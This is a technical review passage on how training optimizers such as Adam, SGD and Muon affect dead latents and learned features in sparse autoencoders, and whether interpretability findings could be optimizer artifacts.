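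Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and the death rate at initialization for 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation was 0.89 for latents that were never selected by TopK and 0.82 for latents that never had a positive input. To show that the offset causes the deaths, they generated artificial data with $\gamma$ set directly, and the share of dead latents rose with $\gamma$ every time. On some layers of real models, the formula predicts too many deaths. Extreme activations are more common in those layers than in a Gaussian, so an occasional extreme token activates a latent that the formula counts as dead.

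### Why training repairs the damage slowly

An SAE can in principle learn to subtract the offset through its bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. Simon and colleagues tracked this on artificial data. At $\gamma = 20$, latents that had died because TopK selected others instead revived within about 200,000 steps, because the selected latents gradually fired less strongly. Latents whose inputs were always negative revived only as the bias learned the offset, and never if the bias was frozen. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

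Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss doesn't solve this problem, because it applies a ReLU to the dead latents first, so a latent with a negative input gets no gradient from it. It does help at moderate $\gamma$, where it keeps other latents from dropping below zero while the winners shrink.

Recovery time depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, but AlphaFold3's offset has a length of about 80,000, compared with 500 for the ESM3 layer. Both started with about 98% of latents dead. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

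The SAE's optimizer may be partly responsible for this. When gradients are steady, Adam moves each weight by about $\eta$ per step, however large the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, each entry of the bias can move by about 100 in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's activation vectors have 384 coordinates, so the bias could reach a length of at most $100 \times \sqrt{384}$, or about 1,960, which is 2.4% of the offset. In their runs, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the offset after 100,000 steps.

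Simon and colleagues argue that the optimizer isn't the cause, because the bias was just as slow with sign descent. But sign descent moves every weight by $\eta$ per step, so it limits the bias's speed as Adam does, and the result doesn't rule out the optimizer. SGD has no such limit because its steps grow with the gradient. However, with inputs this large, SGD would need a much smaller learning rate, and the encoder might still absorb the offset before the bias could, as it does with the other optimizers. Only a run with SGD would show whether the bias learns faster.

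### Centering the data

A simple remedy is to start the bias at the average activation vector, which removes the constant part of each latent's input before training begins. At initialization, this reduced the share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia because few of their latents were dead without it.

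The revived latents are also useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 known biological concepts from a protein database and counted how many were detected well by at least one latent in an ESM3 SAE. An SAE with 2,048 latents covered 61 concepts without centering and 100 with it. Without centering, an SAE with 8,192 latents covered only 73.

Centering can fail in two ways. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors distort the average so much that subtracting it can do harm. On one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialization without centering and 92% with it. Starting the bias at the geometric median, which a few extreme tokens can't shift much, reduced the share of dead latents to zero. Centering also can't help when the vectors vary along too few directions, the problem that Wang, Ge and colleagues found in attention outputs.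 In the genome model Evo1, four directions out of 4,096 account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at initialization even after centering. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction fixed this.

Bricken and colleagues used centering in 2023 and Gao and colleagues did in 2024, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe leaves it out. A study that compares SAEs on an Adam-trained model and a Muon-trained one should center both sets of activation vectors. Otherwise a difference in their offsets could change the number of dead latents, and this would look like a difference in features.

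### Outliers on an axis and offsets in any direction

Kurtosis and $\gamma$ measure different things. Suppose a residual stream has four coordinates and every token's activation vector is close to (2, 0, 0, 0). Kurtosis, as He and colleagues define it, is then about 4, the highest possible value. If every vector is close to (1, 1, 1, 1), it is about 1, the lowest. A rotation turns one case into the other without changing $\gamma$, because it changes neither the length of the average vector nor the total variance. New encoder rows point in random directions, so they are equally likely to be dead in both cases. Simon and colleagues similarly note that one coordinate with a mean of 1,000 does as much damage as ten with means of 316.

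The experiments with SGD, OrthoAdam and SOAP show that Adam concentrates large values in a few coordinates. This concentration can't kill latents at initialization unless Adam also makes the constant offset larger relative to the variation between tokens.

An identity that He and colleagues derive makes the distinction precise. Put the activation vectors of $n$ tokens into the rows of a matrix $X$, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

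$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another, so it is large when they share a big offset. The left side splits the same total into the kurtosis and the correlations between different coordinates. A rotation can move weight between these two terms but can't change the total. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses the identity to explain why SOAP produces fewer outliers than Adam in image compression networks. It argues that Adam pushes the similarity into the kurtosis, while SOAP spreads it over correlations between coordinates. If that is all SOAP does, the right side stays the same, and switching from Adam would not save any latents.

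### Does Adam make the offset larger?

There is good evidence that the choice of optimizer affects one part of the model, the embeddings. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) studies models that use the same embedding vectors to read tokens and to predict them. At each prediction, the gradient pulls the correct token's embedding toward the model's final activation vector $h$ and pushes all the others away, and these movements add up to zero. With three tokens, they might be $0.3h$, $-0.2h$ and $-0.1h$. SGD keeps these proportions, so the average embedding never moves. Adam divides each token's movement by the typical size of that token's gradient, which is smaller for rare tokens. If the third token is rare and its divisor is a third of the others', its movement grows to $-0.3h$ relative to the others. The total is then $-0.2h$, so the average embedding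 drifts away from zero.

To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with 125 to 760 million parameters, using either ordinary Adam for the embeddings or a version that applies the same divisor to every token's embedding. The rest of each model used ordinary Adam. The mean of the embedding vectors was 63% to 82% as long as a typical embedding with ordinary Adam, and 1% to 3% as long with the shared divisor. If all embeddings had the same length, 82% would correspond to a $\gamma$ of about 1.4, though that figure describes the vocabulary rather than running text. The argument also applies only to embeddings. Later layers add their own outputs to the residual stream and could enlarge the offset or cancel it.

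Hernanz's comparison of optimizers suggests the opposite. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between tokens' vectors and we scale every vector to length 1, then $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = c$ and $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2 = 1 - c$, so $\gamma = \sqrt{c/(1-c)}$. Hernanz's averages of about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW correspond to a $\gamma$ of about 0.8 and 0.3. So in this model, Muon produced the larger offset even though it doesn't depend on the axes. Both values are too small to kill many latents, and they come from one place in one small model, but they are a reason not to assume that fewer outliers mean a smaller offset.

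### Testing the chain from Adam to dead latents

The contrast between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 doesn't show that Adam causes dead latents. Simon and colleagues don't report which optimizers trained the two models, but Adam is the default for transformers, so it very probably trained both. If it did, the optimizer can't explain why one has almost no dead latents and the other has 72%. The models also differ in architecture, data and task.

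Other comparisons in the same study show more clearly that Adam alone doesn't explain dead latents. Pythia models, which He and colleagues describe as trained with Adam and prone to outliers, have few dead latents, so Adam and high kurtosis aren't enough to cause the problem. Within ESM3, the share of dead latents ranges from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer, although all the layers come from the same training run. Simon and colleagues distinguish the offsets they study from the outliers that kurtosis detects, and they leave open why $\gamma$ differs so much between models.

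Nobody seems to have trained the same model with several optimizers, then trained SAEs on each version and counted the dead latents. The researchers who trained the 12-million-parameter models mention early evidence that SAE features line up with outlier dimensions, but give no data.

The experiment would take fairly little compute. Adam and OrthoAdam are the best pair to compare, because they train equally fast and differ only in their coordinates. A protein model would be a better subject than a language model, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without any dead latents on every language model they tried. One would first measure kurtosis and $\gamma$ in both versions. If OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis but left $\gamma$ unchanged, the formula would predict the same number of dead latents in both, and the chain would break between kurtosis and $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ fell as well,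 uncentered SAEs on the OrthoAdam version should have fewer dead latents, and centering should remove most of the difference.

Special axes could also affect an SAE through the SAE's own optimizer. Adam's first step for an encoder row keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, which turns the step about 37 degrees away from the gradient if the activation vector looks Gaussian. If one of 1,280 entries is 20 times larger than the rest, the angle rises to about 45 degrees. With 384 coordinates, a $\gamma$ of 15 and the whole offset in one coordinate, it is about 84 degrees, so the step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Centering removes the constant part of an outlier dimension but not the part that varies from token to token, so outlier dimensions could still influence which features an Adam-trained SAE learns, even if every latent stayed alive.

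## Which features a model learns under SGD, Adam and Muon

An SAE can recover a feature only if the model represents it, and the model's optimizer may affect what it represents. Gradient descent tends to learn the strongest patterns in the data first, while Muon learns strong and weak ones at the same speed, as in Singh's factored models. In small experiments, this difference changes which facts a network learns and which cues it uses. Nobody seems to have checked whether it also changes the dictionary an SAE learns from the network.

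### Strong and weak patterns in a linear network

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear network with two weight matrices, $\hat{y} = VUx$, trained to minimize squared error. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyzes this case for inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose the data contain a few independent patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction. A pattern's strength $s$ is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, so patterns that occur often or with large values are stronger.

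If the weights start very small, the network learns each pattern separately. Let $a$ be the size of a pattern in $U$ and $b$ its size in $V$. The network has learned the pattern when the product $\sigma = ab$ reaches $s$. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, the two sizes change at the rates

$$\dot a = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \dot b = a\,(s - ab)$$

Each grows in proportion to the other, so growth is slow at first and then accelerates. If they start equal, $\dot\sigma = 2\sigma(s - \sigma)$, so $\sigma$ grows like $e^{2st}$ while it is small. Because the strength $s$ is in the exponent, strong patterns quickly become much larger than weak ones.

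Muon's steps have equal singular values, so without momentum $\dot a = \dot b = 1$ until the pattern is complete, whatever its strength. Starting from zero, $a = b = t$, and so

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2,\, s)$$

Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, which start at 0.001 under gradient descent:

| Time | Gradient descent, strong pattern | Gradient descent, weak pattern | Muon, strong pattern | Muon, weak pattern |
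|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |

Gradient descent and Muon learn the two patterns in opposite orders, though their time units can't be compared. Gradient descent has nearly finished learning the strong pattern when it has learned 2% of the weak one. Muon finishes learning the weak pattern when it has learned a quarter of the strong one. Gradient descent therefore passes through simpler solutions before the full one, a tendency called simplicity bias that Muon lacks.

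However, both end with strengths of 4 and 1, so the optimizer changes this network's final result only if training stops early. The order of learning matters more when several solutions fit the training data, because the patterns a network learns first may fit the data completely, leaving no error for the others to reduce.

Adam has no such simple formula, because its steps depend on the coordinates.

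### Storing frequent and rare facts

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to facts. A weight matrix can store facts as a sum $W = \sum_i o_i e_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is a vector for a question, such as "the capital of France", and $o_i$ is a vector for its answer. If the vectors for different facts are at right angles, $We_i = o_i$ for every fact. The direction of steepest descent is then $\sum_i c_i\, o_i e_i^\top$, where $c_i$ depends on how often fact $i$ appears and how badly the model still predicts it. Muon replaces every $c_i$ with 1.

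A small example shows why Adam is less predictable. Suppose the capital of France appears nine times as often as the capital of Italy, so that $c$ is 0.9 and 0.1. If each fact has its own coordinate, the descent direction has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1), and both Muon and the sign rule turn it into (1, 0) and (0, 1). If instead the question and answer vectors are both $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ for France and both $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ for Italy, the descent direction has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Muon again gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains both facts equally. The sign rule gives a matrix of ones, which is twice the matrix for the French fact and doesn't include the Italian one. With squared error, the model makes no progress on the rare fact under the sign rule until the error on the frequent one has fallen to a ninth of its starting value.

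In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general result for $K$ facts with orthogonal vectors. They take a single step, just large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of $1 - \epsilon$, and compare the probability of the worst-learned fact. Under Muon it is almost as high, but under gradient descent it shrinks toward zero as $K$ grows. If 20% of the facts account for 80% of the data, their bound on this probability under gradient descent shrinks almost in proportion to $1/K$. Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, learns the facts as evenly as Muon for some choices of vectors, but for others the worst-learned fact's probability shrinks as $K^{-0.3}$.

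*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar model throughout training. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact with frequency $p$ after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/(pt)$, so a fact that is 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many steps. Under Muon, the loss falls exponentially and at the same rate for every fact. Muon keeps an advantage when some training labels are wrong. If group frequencies fall off as the inverse square of their rank, ten times as many steps reduce Muon's remaining loss about 100-fold, and gradient descent's by a factor of at most about three. Li and colleagues also show that sign descent could match Muon if its coordinates lined up with the facts, but the right coordinates aren't known in advance.

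These results assume at least as many dimensions as facts. That rules out superposition, which is the reason for using SAEs. With more facts than dimensions, the gradient has too few singular directions for each fact to have its own. Some directions must combine several facts, and Muon then equalizes the combinations instead of the facts.

### Which weight matrices benefit from Muon

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with 160 million parameters on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some weight matrices and Adam for the rest. In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw on, and the value and output matrices determine what to copy from them. The last column gives the share of the total improvement from switching to Muon:

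| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| First feed-forward matrix | 3.717 | 58% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and both feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

Switching the query and key matrices to Muon helps far less than switching the value and output matrices, even though both pairs have the same number of parameters. Earlier research on editing facts in language models suggests that the matrices that benefit most are the ones that store facts. These matrices include the two that write to the residual stream, where researchers most often train SAEs. If the optimizer affects SAE features, those two matrices would be a natural place to look for the effect.

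Over ten seeds, the value, output and feed-forward output weight matrices also had much more even singular values with Muon than with Adam, from early in training onward. The singular values varied less from seed to seed, too. The evenness is partly a result of Muon's update rule, since a sum of steps with equal singular values tends to have fairly even singular values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take this evenness as support for richer features, but they measured weights, not activation vectors.

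The most direct evidence from Wang, Zhang and colleagues is a test of factual knowledge. They generated biographies of more than 200,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and made some people appear far more often than others. They then trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about these people. For people who appeared often, SGD, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy. For rare people, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave most of the benefit, while using it only for queries and keys gave little. In this task, the optimizer affected which facts a model of a given size knew after a given amount of training.

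### A digit and a pixel

Learning weak patterns quickly helps only if those patterns are useful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests this with images of handwritten digits. The researchers added one bright pixel to each training image, at a position that identified the digit, so a small convolutional network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. They then tested the network on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

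By the end of training, the SGD network followed the shape more often than the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. SGD's preference persisted in a run ten times as long. The shape was the stronger pattern, so SGD learned it first and relied on it for longer, while Muon learned both together.

Making the pixel brighter reversed the result. Once the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, SGD's bias toward strong patterns favored it, and Muon was better at recognizing digits without it. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. Adam could also do worse than SGD on this task.

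In a test more relevant to SAEs, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer. The probe identified both the shape and the pixel perfectly, whether SGD or Muon had trained the network. Both networks therefore represented both features but differed in how much they relied on each. An SAE might find the same two features in each network, and a researcher who compared only the lists of features would then see no effect of the optimizer.

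### Learning a shared rule or separate cases

In another experiment, the optimizer changed how a network organized what it had learned. The task used seven input sources and seven output sources, loosely representing kinds of data such as text and images. Each input source encoded the same four numbers with its own four vectors, and the network had to map each number to a fixed output vector. Each input source had its own encoder and each output source had its own decoder, but all shared one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output sources.

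With SGD, the network also gave correct answers for the 35 pairs left out of training. Its hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, the smallest rank that can represent the four numbers. With the simplified version of Muon, the network learned the 14 training pairs perfectly but did poorly on the rest, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

Speed again explains the difference. A representation that all the sources share gets gradients from every training pair, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a separate representation for each pair. Orthogonalization removes that advantage. The network has no nonlinearity, and both optimizers brought the training loss to essentially zero, so unlike in the two-pattern example, the difference can't disappear with longer training. Nobody trained an SAE on the hidden layers, so this is a guess, but if one reflected this structure,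 it might find four features in the SGD network and many source-specific ones in the other.

A similar test on a small transformer gave a less robust result. The model learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and the researchers then tested it on steps of −2. It succeeded when trained with SGD but failed with Muon, Adam or AdamW. However, the SGD-trained model also failed when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalization or added feed-forward layers, all of which language models normally have. It also failed when they made the attention heads smaller.

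One variation supports the idea that the order of learning matters. AdamW also learned the unseen step when the researchers made the weights trainable one attention head at a time, though its success depended heavily on the learning rate. Changing the order in which Muon saw the step sizes didn't help.

### Robustness and transfer

The broadest results in Muon's favor come from natural data. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-S (a vision transformer), and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and omitted SGD for the language models because it trains them poorly. Lower perplexity is better.

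| Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on misspelled text | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on misspelled text | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |
| ResNet-18, recognizing car models | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, recognizing car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
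| GPT-2, perplexity after fine-tuning on instructions | 16.3 | – | 15.1 |

For the car test, Ruan and colleagues froze the network and trained only a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer, so the accuracy depends directly on what that layer represents. Muon had the best average in every row, but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small, and the GPT-2 Medium figures come from a single run. The order of Adam and SGD reverses between the convolutional network and the transformer.

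The hidden layers differed as well. Ruan and colleagues stacked the activation vectors at each layer into a matrix and calculated its effective rank. The average across the layers of ViT-S was 1.9 with Adam, 3.4 with SGD and 6.9 with Muon. For GPT-2 it was 11.1 with Adam and 16.0 with Muon. In the single GPT-2 Medium run, it was 28.3 with Adam and 29.7 with Muon.

These comparisons give each optimizer the same amount of training rather than training to the same loss, and Muon usually reaches a lower loss. A model that predicts ordinary text better will probably predict misspelled text better too. The results show that Muon is a good choice when the amount of training is fixed, but they don't show whether its advantage comes from learning better features or from getting further in training.

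Their theorems do compare optimizers at equal loss, in a linear classifier whose classes form groups, as dog breeds do. Each input has a group component of size $a$ and a class component of size $b$, and each group has $n$ classes. Let $\rho$ be the strength with which the classifier's outputs separate groups, divided by the strength with which they separate classes within a group. For Muon and for sign descent, this ratio stays constant throughout training:

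$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2 n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{sign}} = 1 + \frac{an}{b}$$

With $a = b$ and eight breeds per group, the ratio is 3 for Muon and 9 for sign descent. For gradient descent, it starts at 9 and stays above Muon's until the loss is extremely small. Muon therefore gives more relative weight to the distinctions between breeds. From this, Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon's outputs have a higher effective rank and a larger average margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

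### Do the data explain the conflicting results?

Much of the conflict arises because the tests reward learning different patterns. The invented biographies are unrelated, so a model has to learn each one separately, and neglecting rare people can only hurt. In the task with seven sources, the general rule is the strongest pattern because every training pair supports it, and learning everything at once leads the network away from it. Gradient descent should do well when the strongest pattern is the one that generalizes, and Muon should do well when weaker patterns also matter.

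The pixel experiment is the best evidence for this explanation because changing only the pixel's brightness reversed the ranking. The other studies differ in model, loss and task all at once. The explanation is also hard to use for predictions about web text, where a weak pattern may be a rare fact, an accident of the sample or a useful skill.

The choice of baseline also explains part of the conflict. The results in Muon's favor mostly compare it with Adam, and those against it with SGD. In the pixel and cycle experiments, Adam shared at least some of Muon's weaknesses. Developers rarely train language models with SGD, so these experiments provide little evidence about what changes when a developer replaces Adam with Muon. One exception, cited in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, is Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 memorizes more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD.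 This fits the results on rare facts, and whether it is a fault depends on what the model memorizes.

### Earlier studies of selective neurons

Researchers noticed before Muon that optimizers affect what individual units respond to. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained small image classifiers and counted the filters that never responded to any training image. A filter is a unit that detects one pattern anywhere in an image. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, with an L2 penalty on the weights, Adam left 71% of filters inactive at a test error of 10.5%. SGD reached the same error with no inactive filters, and produced them only under penalties strong enough to raise its error considerably.

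The effect required the penalty, since Adam left at most 3% of filters inactive without it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that Adam learns more selective filters, which respond to fewer images. In one late layer, Adam's filters had negative biases and fired on at most about half of their inputs, while many of SGD's fired on more than half. A selective filter gets few gradients from the images, but the penalty shrinks it at every step, so it may disappear.

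Adam also strengthens the penalty on filters that receive little gradient from other sources, just as it amplifies small auxiliary losses in SAE training. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from Adam's rescaling, left fewer filters inactive. The share was 40% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it was 3% instead of 47%. The effect also depended on the task and disappeared on the much larger ImageNet dataset. It remained unclear why Adam's filters are more selective.

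Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, trained networks on handwritten digits with SGD, Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam. Park measured sparsity, which is high when few neurons respond to an image, and selectivity, which is high when a neuron responds mainly to one digit. Selectivity is the difference between a neuron's average response to the digit that activates it most and its average response to the others, divided by the sum of the two. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the selectivity is $(0.9 - 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8$. Larger learning rates and smaller batches increased both measures. Researchers who compare optimizers without tuning these settings could therefore mistake an effect of step size for an effect of the update rule.

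Neuron selectivity is also an unreliable guide to SAE features, because each feature can involve many neurons. Suppose two networks represent the same ten digits, one with a separate neuron for each digit and the other with ten directions spread over all its neurons. The first has far more selective neurons, but a good SAE would find the same ten features in both. Adam favors coordinate axes in other settings, so it might make neurons more selective without changing the features.

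### What spectra, probes and accuracy leave open

None of these studies trained an SAE. They measured the singular values of weights and activation vectors, the accuracy of probes, and the models' performance, each of which can change while the list of features stays the same.

Effective rank is not a count of features. GPT-2's average effective rank with Adam was 11, but Gerasimov and colleagues found about 8,550 stable latents per SAE in a GPT-2 model. A few strong directions can dominate the effective rank regardless of what else the layer contains.

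A constant offset in the activation vectors is one such direction, and Ruan and colleagues mention no step that removes it. Suppose 90% of the vectors' total squared length lies along the offset, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions. The effective rank is then 2.2. If the offset's share falls to 50% and the rest stays spread evenly over the same 100 directions, the effective rank rises ninefold, to 20, with no new features. Muon may not reduce the offset, since Hernanz found a larger one under Muon, but Ruan and colleagues would still need to rule out a smaller offset as the cause of the increase.

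Probes can show that a layer contains information about a property the researcher chose in advance, but not whether an SAE would give that property its own latent. In the pixel experiment, probes worked equally well on networks that behaved differently.

To find out whether the features differ, researchers would have to train SAEs on models that have the same architecture, data and loss but different optimizers. No such study seems to exist. Work that combines Muon with interpretability, such as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, uses Muon to train autoencoders on existing models. That paper mainly uses the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base.

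### What flatter spectra could do to an SAE

We can still work out what an SAE would do if Muon made a model's features more equal in strength. Whether Muon does this is conjecture, because equal singular values in the weights don't guarantee features of equal strength.

Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, always at strength $a_i$, and the features point in perpendicular directions. If no latent represents feature $i$, it adds about $p_i a_i^2$ to the mean squared error. An SAE with fewer latents than features reduces its error most by representing the features with the largest $p_i a_i^2$.

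If the model's optimizer makes rare features weak, leaving them out of an SAE adds little error, both because they are seldom active and because they are weak when they are active. For example, leaving out a feature that is active on 1% of tokens at strength 1 adds 10,000 times as much squared error as leaving out one that is active on 0.01% at strength 0.1. If both had strength 1, the ratio would be only 100. If Muon makes rare features stronger than Adam does, some of them might get a latent in an SAE on the Muon-trained model but not in an equally large SAE on the Adam-trained one. Common features would still have a large advantage, because the SAE's loss weights every feature by how often it is active.

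Ruan and colleagues' model gives a more concrete case if we treat the classifier's outputs as activation vectors. Muon and sign descent both produce classifiers that tell every breed apart. But with many groups, eight breeds per group and $a = b$, the differences between breeds within a group make up 44% of the variance under Muon and 8% under sign descent. An SAE with one latent per group would leave those shares unexplained. A researcher who added latents until the SAE explained 90% of the variance would find latents for breeds in the Muon model, but could stop at latents for groups, such as "dog", in the sign descent model.

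Flatter feature strengths could also make an SAE's reconstruction worse. Suppose four perpendicular features are active on a token and a TopK SAE can use only two latents. If the features' strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the two strongest account for 94% of the squared length. If all four have strength 4, any two account for only 50%. The features are the same in both cases, but the SAE on the flatter model would have a much higher error at the same L0.

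At equal L0, an SAE on a Muon-trained model might also mix features more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features to reduce its error. In the earlier calculation, the gain from mixing is proportional to the square of the omitted feature's strength, so raising that strength from 1 to 4 makes the gain 16 times as large. A comparison with an Adam-trained model would therefore need to include several values of L0 for each model.

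The invented biographies would be a good way to test these predictions, because the experimenter knows how often each person appears. One could train models with Adam and Muon to the same loss, with several seeds each, train an SAE of the same size on each model, and count how many people at each frequency have a latent that fires mainly on them. If flatter spectra affect SAEs as this derivation suggests, the counts should be similar for common people and higher under Muon for rare ones. The test should include only people about whom both models answer correctly, because otherwise a missing latent might mean that the model never learned the fact.

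## Which interpretability findings could be artifacts of the optimizer

An optimizer artifact can arise only during SAE training, after the model's weights are fixed. If an SAE on a Muon-trained model had more latents for rare people than one on an Adam-trained model, the extra latents would not be an artifact. The models themselves could differ, and each SAE could represent its own model correctly.

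### What counts as an artifact

An optimizer artifact is a finding about a fixed model that would have been different if the researcher had trained the SAE to the same loss and sparsity with another optimizer. Requiring the same loss and sparsity rules out cases in which one optimizer was merely slower or gave a worse reconstruction.

Dictionaries also vary between seeds, so "would change" has to refer to probabilities. Suppose researchers trained many SAEs with each optimizer and recorded how often three findings appeared (the figures are invented):

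| Finding | Appears with Adam | Appears with Muon | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% of runs | 98% of runs | Neither seed nor optimizer |
| B | 50% of runs | 50% of runs | The seed |
| C | 98% of runs | 10% of runs | Mainly the optimizer |

Only C is an optimizer artifact. A researcher who trained ten Adam SAEs would trust A and C equally.

A finding that appears in every run with every optimizer can still be wrong, because the loss can favor the wrong features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, for example that no latent fires only when another latent is also firing. Suppose a model represents a golden retriever as the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "golden retriever" direction, both at strength 1. Two latents can reconstruct this sum with a total firing strength of 2. One latent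 that points along the sum needs a strength of only 1.41, so the L1 penalty favors it, and the dog latent doesn't fire on golden retrievers. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat golden retrievers as dogs, and changing the optimizer wouldn't correct this mistake.

### The argument and its premises

The case that some published findings are optimizer artifacts has three premises:

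1. Several different dictionaries fit a model's activation vectors about equally well.
2. The optimizer makes some of these dictionaries more likely than others.
3. Published findings depend on the parts of the dictionary that differ.

Seed studies support the claim that several dictionaries fit equally well, but only for part of each dictionary, because many latents reappear in nearly every run. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect these shared latents. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from one well-behaved dictionary, and that the data contain a rich enough range of combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that also reproduces every vector exactly must use at least $2K$ features for some vectors.

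A second theorem covers SAEs with too few latents for all the features. If the sparsity is suitable and the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, the SAE approximately recovers the most common features in its training data. This is true however the SAE reached that loss, so where the theorem's assumptions hold, the optimizer can't change whether common features appear.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a classical way of finding the main directions in data, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

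These results make it unlikely that whole dictionaries are arbitrary. However, they don't rule out an effect of the optimizer, because a bias it imposed on SAEs of every size would also produce matches between sizes. Many of the remaining 30% of features could also be artifacts.

The claim that the optimizer favors some dictionaries over others has much weaker support, since nobody has compared dictionaries trained with different optimizers on the same activation vectors. The best reasons to believe it are indirect. Adam's steps depend on the coordinates in which the activation vectors are written, and Adam treats rare latents differently than SGD and Muon do.

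In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that the training procedure determines which of many codes with the same reconstructions a linear autoencoder learns, and so whether distances between codes agree between runs. For example, a network that encodes two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1) could triple the first number in every code and divide the matching decoder direction by 3 without changing any reconstruction. The first code would then be three times as far from the origin as the second, instead of equally far. In an SAE, sparsity and fixed decoder lengths rule out most of these equivalent codes. The theorem also predicts less well outside its assumptions, and results on ordinary trained networks contradicted several of its predictions.

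Dorrell's tests give some evidence against optimizer artifacts. Real SAEs satisfied the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, though they increasingly failed them on data less similar to it. Standard training therefore seems to get close to an optimum, which leaves less room for errors caused by the optimizer failing to reach one. But several dictionaries could satisfy the same conditions, and the optimizer could still influence which one training reaches.

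Some types of claims depend more than others on the parts of the dictionary that differ between optimizers. A claim that the residual stream contains information about grammar would probably hold even with a completely different dictionary, but a claim that exactly three latents handle apostrophes might not.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the latents most likely to change hardly matter. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of unstable latents from their GPT-2 SAEs, the model's next-token predictions got only slightly worse.

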